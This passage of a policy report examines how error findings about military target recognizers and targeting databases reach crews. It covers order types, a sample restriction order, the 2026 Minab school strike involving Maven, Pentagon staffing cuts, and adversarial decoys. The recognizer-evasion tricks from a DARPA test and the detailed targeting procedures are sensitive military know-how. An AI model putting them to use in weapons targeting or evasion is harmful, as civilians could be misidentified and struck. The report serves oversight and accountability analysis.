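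For the AI program, the guidance was rated explicit only on test planning. It was rated partial on data, traceability, human oversight and management after fielding, while the same guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner. The rules do support monitoring after fielding. Federal purchasing guidance, for instance, encourages agencies to keep their own test data and to set performance standards that a new version must meet before deployment. But Lugo and Davis did not find a standard way to detect drift, a threshold for retraining, or a clear point at which a changed model needs fresh authorization. They warn that a program office may therefore treat a major change to a model as an ordinary software update.

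One analyst assigned all the study's ratings, so nobody knows whether a second would have agreed. The study covers only planning, and a real program office may have written good triggers into its contract. Its list of governing documents leaves out Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's 2024 test manual for AI-enabled systems. Adding them would strengthen the guidance on monitoring but would not supply the triggers. The Pentagon's testing rules leave each program manager and the testers to agree on those, and the directive leaves readers to interpret "substantially."

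The federal purchasing guidance may not help much with weapons either. The White House order groups a companion memorandum with the rules for systems outside national security and calls for a separate policy for national security systems.

Lugo and Davis propose that each AI program define its triggers for monitoring, retraining, rollback and re-authorization in the plan for supporting the product after delivery. For the invented recognizer, these could fit on half a page. If the running error score for any condition set off an alarm, units would be ordered that same day to confirm labels by eye. A random audit showing an error rate above 5% would start retraining. If replay showed more than a handful of new errors, the new version would go back to its developers. If those errors appeared only after release, units would return to the old version. A new vehicle class, sensor or kind of terrain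 would require full re-approval. The program office and the testers can debate the exact numbers before the first wrong label, when neither side yet has a particular model to defend.

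## Turning a finding into a changed order

If the engineers in the dust example agree that the recognizer's labels are unreliable in dust, and the commander accepts their finding, nothing changes for the gunner until someone with the authority puts the finding into a document that crews must follow. The same kinds of documents apply to rule-based and learned recognizers, and an army would also use several of them to restrict a truck with bad brakes.

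The table lists the main American ones, roughly from fastest to slowest. Most of the listed times come from standard procedure, because the armed forces publish very few measurements of how long an order takes to reach the people who must follow it.

| Document | Who may issue it | Whom it reaches | When it lapses | Usual or observed time, and its basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal hold | Any commander, for the units under that command | Whoever is listening at the time | When the commander lifts it, and in practice often at a change of watch | Seconds to minutes. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, almost five minutes passed without one (Navy investigation) |
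| Daily air operations instructions | The commander of air operations in the theatre | Aircrews, air controllers and air defence units | A tasking order covers one day; special instructions stand until replaced | The next day's issue, within a planning cycle of about three days (standard joint procedure) |
| Fragmentary order, which amends an existing operation order | The headquarters that issued the original | Its subordinate units | With the operation, or on a date in the order | Usually hours. In 2003, under ten days for the order that put Patriot launchers on standby (published accounts, which do not give its form) |
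| Safety-of-use message | The Army command that manages the equipment | Every Army unit that holds it | When the command cancels or replaces it | Ten days for a comparable Patriot warning in 1991 (GAO) |
| Urgent change to a technical manual | The office responsible for the equipment | Everyone who holds the manual | It does not lapse; the next edition absorbs it | About two days for an emergency and several weeks for an urgent change (long-standing Air Force rules) |
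| Change to the rules of engagement | The Secretary or the regional commander; lower commanders can usually tighten the rules | All forces in the operation | At the end of the operation, or when replaced | Hours to weeks (no public measurements) |
| Doctrine | The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, or a service for its own forces | Staffs and schools across the force | When a new edition replaces it | Usually a year or more (standard procedure) |

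How quickly a finding changes an order depends mostly on how many people have to agree. A company commander can forbid use of the recognizer in dust without asking anyone, while changing the manual needs an engineer, an editor and a distribution system. Which kind of order changes fastest can vary, because a headquarters can tighten the rules of engagement for its own units within hours but normally has to ask a higher headquarters before loosening them.

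Orders that can be issued quickly tend to reach fewer units. A company commander's hold does nothing for the next battalion, which may have the same recognizer and face the same dust. A force therefore usually needs two documents, a quick one for the crews in danger and a slower one for everyone else who has the equipment. Doctrine is too general to state one recognizer's limit, but it can require a check on targets or leave that decision to the commander.

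### How the documents fall out of step

An order can't normally widen what a manual allows, so at any moment a crew may do only what every document in force permits:

permitted use = manual ∩ safety messages ∩ rules of engagement ∩ current orders

The symbol ∩ means "and also within". Removing a restriction expands permitted use at once, whether or not the recognizer has improved, but loosening the limits in one document changes nothing until the others are loosened too.

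Suppose a brigade restricts the invented recognizer two days after the first error, in an order valid for 30 days, and the office that owns the manual issues its change on day 62. The order expires on day 32. For the next 30 days, the manual still permits use in "clear air" and no document in force mentions dust. At the unit's usual rate of use, crews act on 600 labels in that gap, about 60 of them wrong if the true error rate in dust is 10%. The revision delay was only two days, but the restriction covered just half of the 60 days between the order and the manual change. Anyone who measures revision delay should also record whether the revision stayed in force.

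The opposite mismatch occurs when the retrained model arrives and the manual permits use in dust, but the brigade order still forbids it. This is less dangerous but harder to notice, because nobody gets hurt and so nobody files a report. Crews who know the order is out of date may start to ignore it, and then to question whether other restrictions are still current.

Units also move. A battalion that passes to another brigade comes under that brigade's orders, which may have no paragraph on dust. A unit arriving from home to replace one in the field has trained on the manual, and will learn about the restriction only if the departing unit remembers to mention it. The watch that took over on the Gettysburg had the same problem with its IFF display.

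### The dust limit written as an order

Before the first error, the invented manual contains one sentence on the subject:

> Use the displayed class to identify vehicles in daylight and clear air at ranges under 3 km.

The interim restriction has to give crews more than a warning to be careful in dust. It might read:

> 1. This order applies to every vehicle running recognizer version 4. Check the version on the start-up screen.
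> 2. Before relying on a label, look at the object through the day camera. If you cannot count its wheels, treat the label as "unknown".
> 3. Do not fire on an "unknown" until you have identified it through another sight and your platoon leader has confirmed that no friendly vehicle is at that position.
> 4. This order does not limit your right to defend yourself against an attacking vehicle.
> 5. Whenever you find that a label was wrong, save the image and report the time.
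> 6. Acknowledge by 1800 today. This order stays in force until brigade cancels it in writing. Brigade will review it every 14 days.

Months later, suppose version 5 has passed trials in dust at ranges up to 2 km, but some vehicles have not received it. The replacement order might read:

> Crews of vehicles running version 5 may use the displayed class in daylight at ranges under 3 km, or under 2 km if they cannot count the wheels. The earlier order still applies to vehicles running version 4. The new manual change contains the same limits. Crews who find a difference must follow the stricter text and report it.

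A crew can carry out these orders only if it can observe what they depend on. It can read the version on a screen and measure the range with a laser rangefinder. "Dust" is as hard to judge as "clear air" was, and two gunners will disagree about how much dust counts. A gunner can count wheels in the image, so the order can depend on the wheel count instead of the weather.

The gunner also has to look through the sensor that the recognizer uses. A thermal sight can see through thin dust that blurs a daylight camera. A gunner who checks the air through the thermal sight could conclude that it is clear while the recognizer is working from a blurred daylight picture.

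Any such trigger will sometimes be wrong. Suppose crews identify 20 vehicles a day in dust thick enough to make the recognizer unreliable and 180 in clearer air. If 90% of the first group and 15% of the second fail the wheel test, crews will confirm 18 of the 20 doubtful labels by other means, along with 27 of the 180 good ones. A vehicle parked behind a low wall, for example, will fail the test even in clear air. Engineers could measure both percentages before the order is issued by having gunners apply the test to stored images and comparing the results with the recognizer's errors.

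The developers could instead program the display to withhold the label when image contrast falls below a set value. Crews would then not have to observe or remember anything. But this software change would need its own tests and approval, so it would take longer to reach crews than the order. It would also remove a label that the crew might want when a vehicle is already shooting at them.

### The Minab school strike

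On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late September, so the public account comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. They say a correction existed for more than six years but did not reach the record that planners used.

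The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013 and, by 2016, a fence and a separate school entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. By 2018 they showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation.

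*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an earlier Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool was not connected to the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the official source for developing targets, which dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. Other staff reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody updated MIDB. Someone had noticed the error, but the path back from a field error broke at the reporting step.

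The error came from an old database record that classed the school as a "Revolutionary Guard facility". The reporting does not show that a learned recognizer chose the target or misread an image of the school. The New Indian Express also notes that the available accounts do not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack it.

Planners entered the site, with its uncorrected class, into Maven Smart System, targeting software made by the American company Palantir. Maven then included it among the recommended targets for the first day. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, a language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. Ranking targets is a different task from identifying them, so a ranking program given the wrong class can work as designed and still put a school near the top.

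Counts of the dead differ, but the differences do not affect the account of the database. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. Bloomberg reported nearly 200 dead in June and more than 150, including at least 123 children, in September. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026) reviewed lists of the dead and could immediately match only some names to body bags and caskets.

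### Three accounts of what went wrong

The missing connection is only one of the failures officials have described. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts for records that needed re-verifying, but commanders in a hurry set the alerts aside. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had refreshed the intelligence on mobile and higher-threat sites first, which is sensible when time is short but left fixed buildings like the school largely unverified.

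In Bloomberg's September account, some staff at US Central Command expected Maven itself to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials could not explain why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

These accounts can all be true, since the alerts were in the databases and the staff who trusted Maven may never have seen them, but they call for different remedies. Connecting the analyst's tool to MIDB would have shown the analyst the 2019 remark, though it would not have stopped a commander from setting warnings aside. Teaching staff what Maven checks would help only if someone else checked the rest.

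People reviewed the target. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders are traditionally part of the process, and the New Indian Express reports that confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. If the reviewers all relied on the same record, the additional reviews added little. Planners had also cut list preparation from hours to minutes. Central Command's civilian-harm team, which could have mapped the surroundings, had shrunk from ten people to one and did not review the site. Officials said such reviews had been routine in recent years but were not mandatory, and they could not say whether one would have exposed the error.

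American doctrine also has an optional step for this problem, called target vetting, in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". According to The Decoder, it is unclear whether Central Command carried out the vetting.

### What changed after the strike

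In the clearest reported change, Palantir gave Maven tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. One person familiar with the work said the tools had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many they missed or how often they flagged good records. Staff had already assumed Maven performed a check that Palantir says was not part of its function, so the new tools need their own stated limit, listing which sources they compare and how old those sources may be.

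In June the Pentagon also introduced a project that uses AI agents to do something like automatically checking targets against public sources such as Google Maps. A school that appears on a public map is the easiest case for such a check. Iran could defeat the check by labelling a barracks as a school, so a match should prompt a human review instead of automatically ruling out a strike.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April. An updated section, which the Joint Staff called a key update, tells regional commands to set guidance on civilian injuries and consider criteria for positive identification. The revision came about two months after the strike, which is quick for doctrine, so the staff had probably drafted most of it earlier. The revised doctrine leaves vetting optional and MIDB authoritative. The move to MIDB's replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, although in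 2020 GAO had described MIDB's deficiencies as long-standing.

Straight Arrow News reports that Central Command later refilled only a handful of the civilian-harm posts, whose staff might have caught the error. A Pentagon inspector general's review released in May found that funding for a civilian-harm data platform had ended and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

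The inquiry has been slow to produce anything that other units could use. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and the command was still reviewing them in June. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying CNN, reports that the command shared what it had learned from interviews with only a few officers, although the information might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. By early July, no one had ordered the fuller Defense Intelligence Agency analysis that usually follows such a strike. One source said it could not run alongside the independent inquiry.

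In a 13 July letter on the U.S. Senate (2026) website, lawmakers asked for the complete investigation and a concrete plan for prevention. No plan seems to have been published since, and no public account describes a new rule on what a commander must do when an alert marks a record as old.

### Ways to make a correction arrive

The easiest remedy is to require each unit to confirm that it has received a new limit, and to have headquarters follow up with those that don't reply. The Air Force already asks for more in reprogramming, where units confirm that they have loaded the new table. A reply shows that the message arrived, but a duty clerk can send it without telling any gunners. Required replies would not have helped the analyst in 2019, whose remark wasn't addressed to anyone.

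Requiring commanders to enter a name and a reason before approving a target with an out-of-date record could have made the alerts more effective. Some commanders would have stopped to check, and investigators would know who had not. But if 600 of 1,000 targets carry an alert, commanders will enter a stock reason such as "operational necessity" each time without checking.

Armies should put expiry dates on permissions to use a recognizer, and give restrictions only a review date. If a permission expires, crews lose the use of the recognizer until someone renews it, but if a restriction expires, the old permission returns, as in the gap between day 32 and day 62. Orders usually put the expiry date on the restriction, because it is issued as a temporary change to a permanent manual.

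A target record is also a kind of permission, and its reliability falls with age. If a share *r* of sites changes use each year, the probability that a record is out of date after *t* years is

*P*(out of date) = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

If 1% of records went out of date each year (an invented rate), about 20 of 1,000 would be out of date after two years and about 96 after ten. Most of those sites would not have become schools, but a planner can't tell which ones had without checking.

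Rechecking old target records takes time, and the need is most urgent when planners have little to spare. In 2017, American intelligence staff began updating several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, and the critical ones took more than a year. If every old record on Iran had expired automatically in February 2026, planners would have had a much shorter target list or, more likely, a general waiver. Having records expire in peacetime avoids that problem, as long as renewal requires a fresh look at the target. At Minab, reviewers went over the building several times and left its class unchanged, so a system that extended the expiry date at each review would have shown a recently checked record.

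A single authoritative record solves a different problem, that of several documents giving different limits. For the invented recognizer, the record would be one register with an entry for each model version. Every order and manual page would cite the entry instead of copying its text, so changing the entry would update them all. Vehicles with poor radio links would still carry old copies, so the display should show the copy's date.

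Minab shows a risk of this remedy, because the United States already had an authoritative record and it was wrong. Once planners treat a database as final, they disregard remarks made anywhere else. The revised doctrine calls for the whole targeting enterprise to share data instead of relying on local databases, but it also states that no single system capable of this has emerged.

Linking every tool to the database would help only if an analyst's remark could change a record there. Letting any analyst change a target's class would be reckless, since an analyst can be wrong and a hostile agent could remove real targets from the list. In 2019, it would have been enough to let the analyst mark the record as disputed, which would have kept the site off any strike list until a second person had examined new imagery and signed a decision. False disputes would take up some planning time, and commanders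 would need a quick way to resolve disputes over urgent targets.

Authority over a recognizer's limits should be divided the same way, so that many people can narrow a limit quickly but only a few can widen it. In the invented brigade, any platoon leader could mark the recognizer's labels in dust as disputed, but only the office that holds the test results could clear the mark.

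## What slows or blocks the path in wartime

A platoon leader can dispute a recognizer's labels only if someone has told him how it performs, and he will do so in writing only if he doesn't expect to suffer for it. An engineer then needs the data and the right to change the model, and an office needs enough staff to read the report. War makes all these conditions harder to meet. Most of the evidence here concerns people identifying targets, or the offices that oversee weapons in general. Only one case, a test with US Marines, involved a learned recognizer of the kind a weapon might carry.

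### Secret limits

Armed forces classify many test results because an enemy who learns that a recognizer fails in dust could attack in dust. But classification also keeps a recognizer's limits from some of the people who need to know them. A gunner may have no classified terminal in his vehicle, and an allied crew with the same equipment or the contractor's engineer may lack the clearance.

US Southern Command, which runs American operations in Latin America and the Caribbean, changed its identification rules in 2026, but a spokesperson would not describe the changes, citing operational security. The command stopped its strikes on suspected drug-smuggling boats in late June and resumed them in August. According to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade*, an inspector general told Congress that the command had used the pause to evaluate its strike procedures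 and to help Venezuela after an earthquake. The command then issued the revised guidance "to enhance positive identification" of vessels before it fires on them.

The command has a fair reason for keeping its criteria secret, since smugglers who knew them could disguise their boats. But it also declined to say whether concern about innocent victims had prompted the review, which would be of little use to smugglers. The public doesn't know whether people or software identified the boats, and so can't tell whether the finding applies to other recognizers.

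Lessons can be lost in the same way. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes how the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the Pentagon's center for reducing civilian harm, studied the 2025 American air campaign in Yemen. The study, which is classified, looked for lessons for wars in which US forces lack control of the air and good information. A defense official said that when the center tried to examine the strikes themselves, others "boxed out" its staff.

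The best reply is to separate the instruction from the reason for it. Intelligence agencies already put a "tear line" in some reports, and the text below it is safe for readers with a lower clearance. In the dust example, crews and allies could receive the order to distrust a label when they cannot count the wheels, while the error rates at each contrast level stay secret. An enemy who captured the order would learn that blurred images cause trouble, which he could have guessed.

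Allies also learn about each other's errors by meeting. Allam and Rose (2026), in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*, reported that no American delegation would attend a September 2026 meeting at NATO headquarters of a group the United States had co-founded. American officers can still share warnings privately, but they have lost a regular occasion to do so.

### Fear of blame

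Near misses are the most common errors and the easiest to hide. A gunner who reports that he nearly fired on a friendly truck puts his own mistake on file, and if he stays quiet, probably nobody will ever know. Safety investigations protect witnesses, but only when an incident is serious enough to be investigated.

Civil aviation's usual remedy is confidential reporting. Since 1976, NASA, which cannot punish anyone, has collected reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers and removed the names. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes.

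The best-known figures on whether such protection raises reporting come from Denmark, where a 2001 law shielded air traffic controllers who reported their errors. Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Most of the increase came from minor events. Reports of two aircraft passing closer than the rules allow rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, and this threefold rise is probably a better guide to what an army could expect for dangerous misidentifications. The law also made reporting compulsory and penalized failure to report, so the figures don't isolate the effect of confidentiality.

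In a confidential scheme for reporting recognizer errors, engineers would have to match each report with the sensor recording, so someone outside the chain of command must keep the vehicle and time on file while withholding the crew member's name. A sudden rise in reports would also look like a sudden rise in errors. Engineers who keep a running error score should restart it on the day the scheme begins, or they will mistake crews' greater willingness to report errors for a decline in the recognizer's performance.

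Many people object to no-blame rules where civilians have died. Sarah Yager, Human Rights Watch's Washington director, said the strike that hit the school in Minab "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". She wants the United States to publish the findings and to discipline or prosecute those responsible. A force can do that and still protect a gunner who reports a mislabeled truck if its no-blame rules don't cover deaths or recklessness, much as the aviation scheme doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The hard case is a commander who reports that he ignored an alert and nothing went wrong. Protecting him lets the force learn how often alerts are ignored, but he may conclude that ignoring them is acceptable.

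Confidentiality would also do little to protect someone whose job is to report errors openly. The Intercept reports that Wes Bryant, the center's chief of harm assessments, lost his post after he blew the whistle on the cuts to civilian protection. More than 30 of his colleagues left in the same year, so he might have gone anyway. Officials who saw this may still conclude that speaking out could lose them their jobs.

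### Contracts

A recognizer's maker may own the training data, the model, or the legal right to modify it. If so, the government can't correct wrong labels without a new agreement, even after a unit proves they are wrong. The Pentagon has the same problem with hardware. GAO has reported for years that the Pentagon lacks much of the technical data it would need to maintain the F-35 without the contractors.

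Even test results can become inaccessible. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, relies on a data repository managed by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center that sells no weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to end contractor support within seven days. The resulting work stoppage disrupted access to test data for about two months, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). In its letter to Congress, GAO raised the question of whether the Pentagon needs its own repository.

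Makers also have little reason to propose a narrower limit. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, notes that the government indemnifies military contractors against product liability, so the losses from defects fall on taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians. Wanting to win the next contract gives contractors a reason to make dependable products, but also a reason to make confident claims about them.

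Crootof, a law professor, describes one company that did state a limit. Anthropic told the Pentagon that its language model, Claude, was not reliable enough for use with autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company's defence model a supply chain risk. She believes the label was meant to punish Anthropic and deter others. She also argues that a seller's admission of weakness is believable because it costs the seller money, though the inference is weaker if the company had other objections to such weapons. A language model isn't a target recognizer, but companies that make recognizers will have noticed how the Pentagon responded.

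The remedy is to settle the rights to the data and the model before the purchase. The government would own the labeled field images and hold a copy of the model with its training records, and the contract would set a deadline for corrections. Developers will charge more for this, and some will refuse to hand over a model that they also sell elsewhere. Even under a poor contract, a commander can order crews to disregard a label without asking the developer, but he needs the error figures to do so sensibly. If the government can afford only one of these rights, it should therefore buy access to the field data.

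### The staffing cuts

In 2025 the Pentagon cut staff who study civilian harm and staff at DOT&E, the office that checks whether weapons work. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* gives a little under 200 civilian harm staff before the cuts, while Fadel and Bowman (2026), in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*, give more than 150. For DOT&E, Military Times (2026), reporting GAO's findings, gives 126 authorized civilian posts, while The Washington Times (2025) gives 82 civilians at work. The Defense Technical Information Center, which stores and distributes the Pentagon's technical reports, was due to lose nearly three-quarters of its staff, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

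| Office | Before the cuts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian protection staff, whole department | Just under 200 (ProPublica) or more than 150 (Fadel and Bowman) | About two dozen |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 in January 2025 | 9 by the end of 2025 (The Intercept) |
| US Central Command's civilian protection team | 16 (ProPublica) or 10 (The Intercept) | 1 |
| DOT&E civilian posts | 126 authorized | 30 ordered, 45 by September 2025 (Military Times) |
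| Defense Technical Information Center | 154 | 40 planned (DefenseScoop) |

The civilian-harm program was the closest thing the Pentagon had to a department-wide channel for misidentifications. Its data platform, which lost its funding, was due to start work on 1 October 2025, according to the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG, 2026). The platform would have given every command the same form for reporting harm and a place to keep the lessons. The Army also reopened a school for "red teams", which challenge proposed identifications before a strike, but then stopped funding its instructors. The program was already behind schedule before these cuts. Commands struggled to hire qualified staff, and the program's steering committee did not assign responsibility for each task until December 2024, with less than a year left.

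Meanwhile there was more possible civilian harm to examine. When Airwars tried to submit evidence of civilian casualties from the January 2026 attack on Venezuela, Southern Command had no mechanism for receiving it, and the Pentagon referred Airwars to the nine people left at the center. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, reported one active civilian casualty investigation after 13,629 munitions in the war against Iran. He said only one of a few dozen allegations matched a US strike. That may be right, but a command with one person working on civilian casualties would probably find few matches in any case. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents, though some of those will have been Israeli strikes.

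At DOT&E, the number of weapon programs under oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some had finished testing, and others had merged or ended. The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, often outside their expertise, and that the office was short of electronic warfare specialists. They warned that weapons might reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, though GAO found no confirmed case. The office's reorganization also closed the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which would likely have handled work on testing AI.

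GAO separately advised the Pentagon to collect lessons from its 2025 workforce cuts. The Pentagon agreed, and GAO lists the recommendation as open.

### The Pentagon's defence of the cuts

Hegseth argued that the test office was slowing down the delivery of weapons. Military Times (2025) quotes his memorandum, which referred to "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". He projected savings of $300 million a year, and that November he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." His argument deserves to be taken seriously, because a weapon still in testing protects nobody. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior officials accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding but objected to the loss of independent oversight. For a recognizer, the trade makes sense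 only if someone watches for errors after delivery, because crews will meet the untested conditions in combat.

Defense officials told Stars and Stripes (2025) that the aim on civilian protection was to let commanders concentrate on "lethality". The Under Secretary of War for Policy told the inspector general that the department was obeying the law because it had appointed the required senior official and the center still had full-time staff. The Under Secretary added that the program should reflect the current leadership's priorities. The inspector general disagreed that the department was obeying the law, because the law also assigns work to the official and the center.

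The commanders the cuts were supposed to help did not want them. ProPublica reports that Hegseth offered them three options early in 2025. Nine commands chose the mildest, a 65% cut, and two refused all three. Central Command warned in a memorandum that losing the staff would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification", but the Army's civilian leadership favoured abolishing the program. In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief proposed restoring it to 70 posts, but Hegseth had not approved the proposal by the end of August.

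Software may replace some of the labour. The Intercept reports that in an Army exercise, an AI assistant cut the time needed to assess the civilian surroundings by 97%. The center's report, as The Intercept describes it, gives the time saved but no measure of accuracy. A faster assessment based on an old record would still repeat any error in it.

### Enemies who adapt

In August 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers. Ukrainian officials claimed the copies had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drone crews had presumably looked at the decoys and mistaken them for real launchers, and a learned recognizer might have done no better. If the Russians had then ordered crews to check for engine heat before calling in a missile, the Ukrainians could have heated the next decoy with a stove.

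The race between a limit and the next trick has simple arithmetic. If the enemy changes its methods every *T* days, and a revised limit takes *D* days to reach crews after each change, then

share of the time that the limit is up to date = 1 − *D*/*T*, or zero if *D* is longer than *T*

If the enemy introduces a new trick every 30 days, a recognizer's stated limit is up to date 80% of the time when revisions take six days, and 20% of the time when they take 24 days. If the manual takes 60 days to change, crews are always reading about an earlier trick. These figures somewhat understate the value of slow revisions, because an enemy keeps using old decoys for as long as they work, so a late warning about them is still useful.

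Crootof recounts a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight Marines tried to get past a recognizer trained to detect Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree, and the recognizer detected none of them. Any soldier could think of such tricks, and an enemy can find many of a recognizer's limits by trial and error, which weakens the case for keeping those limits secret. The test also suggests that the best response is to pay people to fool the recognizer before the enemy does. The stated limit should describe what they find in general terms, because "Do not rely on the absence of a detection at night" will stay useful longer than a warning about boxes.

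### The case against quick restriction

A commander who narrows a recognizer's use takes something away from crews under attack. If they have to confirm each label through a second sight, an enemy vehicle may shoot first. Whether that price is worth paying depends on numbers, and a made-up month in the dust example shows which ones matter. Of 600 vehicles the crews identify in dust, 590 are friendly or civilian and 10 are enemy. Suppose the recognizer labels the 590 as hostile at some error rate *e*, and that gunners who trust it still catch nine out of ten of those mistakes. Then

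wrongful attacks in a month = 590 × *e* × 0.1

An error rate of 2% would produce about one mistaken attack, and a rate of 10% about six. Suppose that mandatory confirmation prevents all of them but lets three of the ten enemy vehicles shoot first. If a commander regards the two kinds of harm as equally bad, confirmation reduces total harm when the error rate is above about 5% and increases it when the rate is lower. More enemy vehicles on the road would raise that threshold and make a cautious order harder to defend.

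Crews will also stop reading the limits if they receive a new one after every error, just as the commanders before Minab set aside alerts about old records.

The military objection is sound as far as orders go, but it doesn't justify withholding the information. In the dust example, the estimated error rate ran from 2.7% to 36%, depending on which errors had come to light, and the break-even point lies between those figures. A commander who hasn't heard about the reports will assume the 2% in the manual and conclude that a restriction isn't worthwhile. ExecutiveGov reports that Hegseth, in his memorandum on counter-drone approvals, asks commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. They can't weigh the second risk without knowing where the equipment errs.

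Headquarters can therefore send the warning at once, with the number of errors and the number of labels checked. Commanders, who can see how many enemy vehicles are nearby, can then decide whether to restrict the recognizer. This puts a burden on them, and some will choose badly, but they would at least be deciding deliberately.

Some evidence suggests that care in identification and military success go together. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents in Afghanistan, in which special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. Better intelligence could have caused both improvements, so the study does not prove that restrictions help, but it is evidence against the assumption that greater care always reduces effectiveness.

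### What war speeds up

Some channels are fast even in wartime. Emergency reprogramming of radar tables, the 1991 rewrite of the Patriot's code, the Red Sea reviews and, by their developers' account, Ukrainian software updates were all quick. In each case the equipment or a crew produced usable data, and engineers had the authority and money to act on it. Combat may also yield more examples in a month than a test range does in a year, and few program offices will dispute funding while a ship is under attack.

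The slow channels require someone to visit a site, hear witnesses or get several offices to agree. Wreckage on enemy-held ground is out of reach. The officers who would write up lessons are running the next operation, and a busy unit will drop random audits first.

The Joint Staff defends the slow pace of its channel. The inspector general had recommended that it work with the civilian protection center to "standardize and expedite" guidance drawn from past incidents, such as a policy on positive identification. The Joint Staff's vice director asked to have the word "expedite" deleted, saying that speeding up its five-phase process would risk the quality of the lessons. The policy office agreed that standardization mattered more than speed, but the inspector general kept the word. The concern about quality is reasonable, since a wrong lesson sent to every command does widespread damage. But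 the five phases were never the only way to warn people, and a sample policy takes far less work than a finished study.
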